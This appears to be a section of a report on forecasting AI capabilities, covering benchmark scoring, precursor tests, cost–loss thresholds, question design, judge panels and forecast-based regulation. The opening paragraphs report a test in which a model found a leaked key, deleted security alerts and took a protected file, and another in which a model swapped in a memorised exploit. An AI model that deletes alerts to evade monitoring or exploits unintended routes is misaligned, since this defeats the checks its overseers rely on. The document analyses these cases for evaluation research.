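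In cybersecurity, it is often unclear whether an unexpected method is cheating. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex had to reach a protected file without setting off too many alarms. It set off the alarms, found a key in a system log, used the key to delete the alerts and then took the file. OpenAI fixed the leak and ran the scenario again. The model failed this time, and that is the official result. But real networks also contain leaked keys, and OpenAI calls the method "realistic but unintended tradecraft". The official result measures whether the model can solve the intended problem, which is different from whether it would get the file.

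Two benchmarks in the Astra system card differ in whether they give credit for exploiting a flaw other than the intended one. On ExploitBench, the model gets full credit if any of its five attempts takes control of the target. In one case, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one it recalled. The same attack would earn no credit on ExploitGym, where a judge has to confirm that the model used the intended flaw. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may therefore partly reflect its memory of published flaws. OpenAI suspected this and built a new set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

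The software around a model can affect its score as much as the grading does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation gives two scores for Astra from the same day: 62.7% with its standard test software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. The higher score may be more relevant to a question about what people can do with Astra, if they have the same software. A question that sets a minimum level between 63% and 99% would resolve differently under the two set-ups.

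### Do weaker capabilities appear first?

Developers hope to get early warning of dangerous capabilities by testing for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that they expect a model to acquire first. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators identify a threat, decide which precursors a model would need, design safer tasks that stand in for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer is supposed to stop until it has adequate precautions.

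The procedure rests on two assumptions:

- The precursors have to be necessary. If a model can reach the dangerous capability by another route, a failed precursor test proves nothing.
- The gap between precursor and danger has to be long enough for a test to fall within it. A shared cause, such as a better training method, could produce both at once.

Barnett and Thiergart think that neither assumption can be rigorously justified at present.

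If a precursor appears two months before the dangerous capability and evaluators test every three months, they have a two-thirds chance of testing during those two months. If each test has a 60% chance of detecting the precursor when it is present, the chance of a warning is 40%. Testing every month would guarantee at least two tests in that period and raise the chance to 84%, if misses were independent.

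OpenAI's list of three skills for cyberattacks is an example of the first assumption. The company inferred the skills from past attacks, all presumably led by people, and an AI system might not need the same ones. Operational consistency may matter less to an attacker that can easily make thousands of attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex, on a small scale, took a route that the test's designers had not expected when it exploited the log.

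The record so far is broadly consistent with the expected order. OpenAI declared High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and Critical in September. GPT-5.3-Codex solved no scenarios on CyScenarioBench. Of ten scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol later solved six at least once, and Astra solved nine at least once. But seven months is a short time to develop safeguards. The February declaration was also precautionary, so the real gap between the two capabilities may have been shorter. A developer that declares the lower level early will make its warning system look better than it is.

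Progress in biology has been less orderly. In SecureBio's evaluations, Astra achieved the highest scores yet on two virology tests but scored lower than Sol on a test of advanced biology (61.6% against 67.6%). If skills don't improve together, passing or failing one test is weaker evidence about the others. Forecasters who treat a precursor as a sign that the dangerous capability is near therefore need evidence from that field. Howe's alarm, for example, stopped being reliable once its early sign was useful to the models in itself.

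### Cautious declarations as evidence for scoring

The case for declaring early rests on unequal costs. Let p be the probability that a model has the capability, C the cost of unnecessary safeguards and L the loss if a dangerous model goes without them. Declaring is better when p × L exceeds (1 − p) × C, that is, when

p > C/(C + L).

If L is 20 times C, a developer should declare at any probability above about 5%. Waiting for proof would mean releasing models that it considers quite likely to be dangerous. Fortune (2025) quoted one defender of the ChatGPT agent decision, who said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections, even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the decision as an example for other developers.

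By the same formula, such declarations are poor evidence for scoring, because a yes means only that the developer's probability was above its cut-off. Suppose two companies both think there is a 15% chance that their models have a capability. One has a cut-off of 5% and the other 50%, so only the first declares that the capability has been reached. A forecaster who also says 15% for each gets a Brier score of 0.72 for the first company and 0.02 for the second, although she was equally right about both.

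Developers can also be biased against declaring that a capability has been reached. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a Critical level requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Such a rule gives a developer a reason to interpret doubtful evidence as showing that the level has not been reached. The bias may therefore vary by company and by level, which makes it hard to correct with a single false-alarm rate.

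OpenAI's declarations suggest that a precautionary label can mean very different things. For Astra in cybersecurity, the company replaced "cannot rule out" with a definite finding after 25 days. In biology, it first treated a model as High in July 2025 and still called the label precautionary more than a year later, for a much stronger model. A scorer who counted both as confirmed capabilities in the month of the first announcement would have been nearly right about cybersecurity but still could not tell whether the biology score was correct.

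## Choosing a rule and writing the question

The right rule depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform. A detection rule fits if one success would do all the damage or make the discovery, because the decision-maker needs to know the chance of at least one success. A threshold rule fits if the benefit comes from doing a job repeatedly, because she needs to know whether the success rate is high enough.

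No general scale of AI capability can replace this choice. A higher benchmark score usually means a better system, but equal gains in score need not be equal gains in anything people care about. On METR's revised tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. The increase in hours was larger than all earlier progress combined, but it was little more than one doubling. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem because whether a result reaches a level does not depend on how the scale is spaced, though someone then has to explain why that level matters.

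### Flying and discovery

Two plausible claims are each only partly right: that an autopilot is useless unless it is almost perfectly reliable, and that a system that searches for scientific breakthroughs is valuable even if it rarely succeeds.

Suppose a flight takes 10,000 control decisions and any uncorrected error causes a crash. If the autopilot gets one decision in 10,000 wrong, 63% of flights crash. At one error in a million, 1% do. The number of decisions therefore makes the minimum level for each one extremely high. This amounts to a detection rule applied to failures, since one failure is enough to cause the harm. But a weaker autopilot is still useful if a human pilot can take over. If the pilot catches 99% of errors, an autopilot with one error in 10,000 crashes on 1% of flights instead of 63%. A question about such a system has to state whether it works alone.

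Suppose a system finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 500. If software can check the proofs, failed attempts matter little, and the user mainly cares whether a correct proof turns up within her budget. If an expert needs two days to check each attempt, one discovery takes about 1,000 days of checking, and raising the success rate to one in 50 would save 900 of them. At the original success rate, an expert who wrongly approves 1% of bad proofs would also accept about five bad proofs for every correct one. So a detection rule suits discovery only when successes can be recognised reliably and with little effort.

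For routine work, similar arithmetic gives the minimum level. If each success saves $20 and each failure costs $80 to repair, the system breaks even at a success rate of 80%. With a minimum level of 50%, the question could resolve yes for a system that loses $30 per task on average.

### Which probability to compare with the cost

Suppose an AI agent has a 0.2% chance of leaking a customer database each time it does a job, and a company plans to run the job 1,000 times. By the detection formula, the chance of at least one leak is 86%, even though the 0.2% rate is far below a 50% threshold.

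Weather forecasters have a standard rule for deciding when protection is worth buying. Let C be the cost of protection and L the loss that it would prevent. As Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain in *Decisions, decisions…!*, the user should act when the probability of the event, multiplied by L, exceeds C. In other words, she should act when

probability > C/L.

Suppose the first leak would cost the company $10 million and later leaks would add no further loss, because the data would already be public. If protecting all 1,000 jobs costs $500,000, C/L is 5%.

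| Probability | Value | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| At least one leak in 1,000 jobs | 86% | yes |
| A leak in one particular job | 0.2% | no |
| The agent's leak rate is at least 50% | practically 0% | no |

The right probability here is 86%, because the protection covers all 1,000 jobs and a single leak causes the whole loss. Without protection, the company's expected loss is about $8.6 million. The 0.2% would be right for deciding whether to protect one job, but then C would also have to be the cost of protecting one job. At $500 per job, C/L is 0.005%, well below 0.2%. It is easy to mismatch the probability and the cost when a laboratory reports a rate per attempt and the price of protection covers a whole year.

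If every leak cost another $10 million, even the 86% figure would understate the value of protection. The company should expect two leaks on average, so protection would be worth up to $20 million. A forecast question for this company should ask how many leaks will happen.

The cut-off in the previous section, C/(C + L), counted safeguards as a cost only when they turned out to be unnecessary. Here the company pays C whether or not a leak would have happened, so the cut-off is C/L. The difference is small for serious hazards. If L is 20 times C, the two cut-offs are 4.8% and 5%.

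The cost–loss rule also helps to interpret Brier scores. Palmer and Richardson cite a 1966 result by Allan Murphy that a standardised Brier score equals the value of the forecasts averaged over users with every ratio C/L between 0 and 1. This average describes people who make decisions about AI hazards poorly, because they mostly have low ratios. For a company with a ratio of 5%, forecasts of 30% and 90% lead to the same action, while forecasts of 3% and 7% lead to opposite ones. Yet if no leak happens, the Brier scores for 3% and 7% differ by only 0.004.

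The rule minimises the average loss, which may be the wrong aim for someone who could not survive a very large loss. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) works through an example with 30 possible events, each with a one-in-30 chance and a cost–loss ratio of 10%. Average losses are lowest with a false-alarm rate of 8%, but a high percentile of total losses is lowest at 23%. On the curve Stephenson assumes, the higher rate catches about 75% of events instead of 47%. A company that fears ruin therefore has reason to act at probabilities below C/L.

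### One vague question, rewritten as three

The question "Will AI be able to break into a well-defended company network by the end of 2027?" leaves nearly everything unspecified. The table lists ten things that a question about an AI capability must specify, with sample wording. The developer D, the evaluator E and the test network R are invented.

| What to fix | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| System | D's most capable model on sale on 1 December 2027, with refusals switched off |
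| Task | Copy a marked file from version 2 of R, a simulated company network with active defences, without human help |
| Attempt budget | 100 separate attempts, each with up to 24 hours and 100 million tokens |
| Elicitation | E's published agent software; D may adjust the prompt beforehand but not between attempts |
| Grader | Software checks the file, and a person reads the log of every apparent success |
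| Minimum level | One success for the detection question, 50 for the threshold question |
| Evidence source | A report published by E by 31 March 2028 |
| Cheating | Exploiting the test software is a failure; an unplanned route through the network is a success |
| Nobody tests | The resolver annuls both capability questions |
| The source changes its scale | Only results on version 2 count; without them, the resolver annuls both capability questions |

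These terms allow three separate questions:

1. Will the model succeed in at least one of the 100 attempts?
2. Will it succeed in at least 50 of them?
3. Will E publish a report on 100 such attempts by 31 March 2028?

Suppose a forecaster gives the three questions probabilities of 60%, 10% and 50%. If E reports three successes, her Brier scores are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.25. If she had been asked only the original question, she would have had to guess whether to answer 60% or 10%. Her first probability should never be below her second, so the organisers can easily check for careless answers.

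The detection question needs the stricter grader because one false success in 100 attempts is enough to produce a wrong yes. The same error would rarely change the answer to a question that requires 50 successes.

With a separate question about publication, forecasters don't have to account for doubts about reporting in their other two forecasts, but annulling those forecasts when results aren't published can introduce a bias. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and D lets E publish 80% of the time after a success but only 40% of the time after a complete failure. Two-thirds of the published results would then contain a success, and forecasters who said 50% would seem to have guessed too low. If E commits before testing to publish whatever it finds, this bias disappears.

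The last row of the table would have helped with the survey question about OpenAI's CBRN score, which lost its meaning when the company replaced its framework. The sample wording is strict and might cause many annulments. A question writer who wants fewer could accept version 3 of the network if E tests enough models on both versions to show how the results compare.

### How often sources change their scale

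*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) was planned as a forecast of AI milestones from public records but became an audit of those records, covering 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to 12 August 2026. Forecasters often extrapolate capability from training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, but only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon.

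Costa also compared METR's original and revised time horizons for seven systems measured on both sets of tasks. If one model's time horizon was twice another's on the old tasks, it was about 2.3 times the other's on the new ones (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6). A resolver therefore cannot convert an old minimum level, such as eight hours, by adding a fixed percentage. Seven systems are too few for an accurate conversion. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take about 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions, depending on the benchmark. The calculation also treats the old measurements as exact, although their intervals were wide.

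Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR. If many forecast questions rely on one source, a single flaw in its method can change all their answers at once. But Costa chose systems partly for a study of compute and time horizons, and the 52 results appear to be two time horizons for each of 26 systems, so the wider literature probably relies less on a single source.

Costa's list of what a forecast should report overlaps with the ten items above. It adds how much the sources depend on one another, and a plan, fixed in advance, for testing the forecasting method on past data, including periods after the measurements changed.

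### Questions written by AI

Writing questions this carefully takes time, and Bosse and colleagues tried to automate it. Their system used language models with web access to turn 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, into 14,073 draft questions. Other models then rated each draft, and the system kept only those with the top rating for overall quality, for clarity and for whether an automatic resolver could settle them. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. The researchers also planned to use a trial forecast to exclude trivial questions, but they kept these because there were so few.

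Some flawed questions got through. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of the questions and rejected 12 (8%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 25 as trivial or uninteresting. When an expert later resolved 100 questions by hand, three had to be annulled, and the researchers used this result to estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%. The two rates come from different samples and reviewers, but they may also differ because an ambiguity matters only if the question's wording doesn't clearly cover what happens.

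The expert took 13 minutes per question on average, so checking all 1,499 would take about 325 hours. Checking only the 131 on which the three AI resolvers disagreed would take about 28 hours, but it would miss any question to which all three gave the same wrong answer, as seems to have happened with the question about US sanctions in the first section.

A more basic limitation is how the system chooses minimum levels. It instructs its AI question writer to pick the number whose outcome is most uncertain, and the researchers treat relevance to decisions as secondary. This helps compare forecasters, because near-certain questions do little to separate good ones from bad, but it is less useful to a decision-maker. Suppose forecasters expect a score of 62%, give or take 12 points, and a developer will add security measures at 50%. The system would set the level near 62%, where forecasters are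 evenly split. If the question resolved no, the developer still wouldn't know whether the model had reached 50%. None of the 12 topics in the question set was about AI, so the error rates for capability questions could also be higher.

### Panels of judges

Some important questions have no suitable benchmark, and some capabilities are achievable but have not been demonstrated because nobody has tried. Suppose someone in 2000 forecast that by 2020 a program would learn to play the board game Othello better than any human, purely by playing against itself. Later methods could very probably have done it. But if nobody built the program, a strict resolver would record a no, and the forecaster would lose points for wrongly expecting someone to build it.

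A panel can resolve a different question, which is whether such a project would have succeeded with the technology of 2020 and a fixed budget. The question writer has to name the judges or explain how she will choose them, and state how sure they must be, for example 95%. A panel could also decide whether a four-minute film is coherent or whether an AI system's research would deserve publication. Cotra had to judge both alone.

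If five judges each spend two hours on a question, the panel uses ten hours of expert time, nearly 50 times the average for manual resolution in the study by Bosse and colleagues. Panels make sense for a few important questions, or for disputes that a quicker process has failed to settle.

The main objection to using judges is that they are subjective, so forecasters are predicting opinions. This is a serious problem if the judges' views are harder to predict than the technology. Voting helps somewhat. If each of five judges is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But judges with similar backgrounds tend to make the same mistakes, and their agreement can be mistaken for accuracy. Among the three AI resolvers, the two with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on about 100.

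Organisers can measure how subjective panel judgements are by giving a sample of questions to two separate panels and publishing how often they disagree. They can also draw judges at random from a larger pool, so that forecasters have less reason to study particular judges' tastes. Neither step removes the subjectivity, but a benchmark also depends on somebody's judgement about which tasks to include and how to grade them, and a panel at least gives its reasons for each decision.

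### Forecasts that trigger regulation

The choice of rule would have legal consequences if regulators acted on forecasts. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI forecasters with access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. The forecasters would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months. If the probability rose above a set level, the laboratory would have to pause development until the probability fell back below that level. Abaluck argues that regulators who wait for a model to demonstrate a dangerous capability may act too late.

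In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. Forecasters estimate the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause. The question combines both rules, because one incident is enough but it must reach a minimum number of deaths. If the deadliest such incident killed 900,000 people, the question would resolve no. A panel would probably have to decide whether the model was a substantial cause.

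A regulator could instead base its trigger on the probability that the model will reach a 50% success rate at some dangerous task. That trigger would stay off for a model that succeeded once in 500 attempts, even if thousands of people were using it to attempt the task.

Abaluck says that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would require immediate action, but otherwise leaves the trigger level open. The cost–loss rule can be used to set it. Suppose a pause costs $50 billion, a disaster would kill a million people, and society values each life at $10 million. The loss is then $10 trillion, and the trigger level is C/L, or 0.5%. This assumes that the pause would prevent the disaster. If it only lowered the probability from 3% to 2.6%, the reduction of 0.4 percentage points would not justify the cost. Abaluck acknowledges that forecasts of how much a policy would change the risk are more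 relevant in principle, but expects them to depend heavily on the policy's details.

Checking calibration at such low probabilities would take decades, as it would for the epidemic forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Abaluck would therefore test the forecasters on more frequent events, such as model release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. Success on these would be only indirect evidence that they can forecast disasters. Abaluck's analysis of public forecasting data also suggests that the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the median public participant and less accurate than superforecasters.

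The trigger would make calibration harder to check. Each forecast assumes that the laboratory releases the model, so if a high forecast stops the release, the resolver has to annul it. Only forecasts below the trigger level would be scored. Forecasters who wrongly called safe models dangerous could therefore keep a clean record indefinitely, while the opposite error would be discovered only after a disaster.
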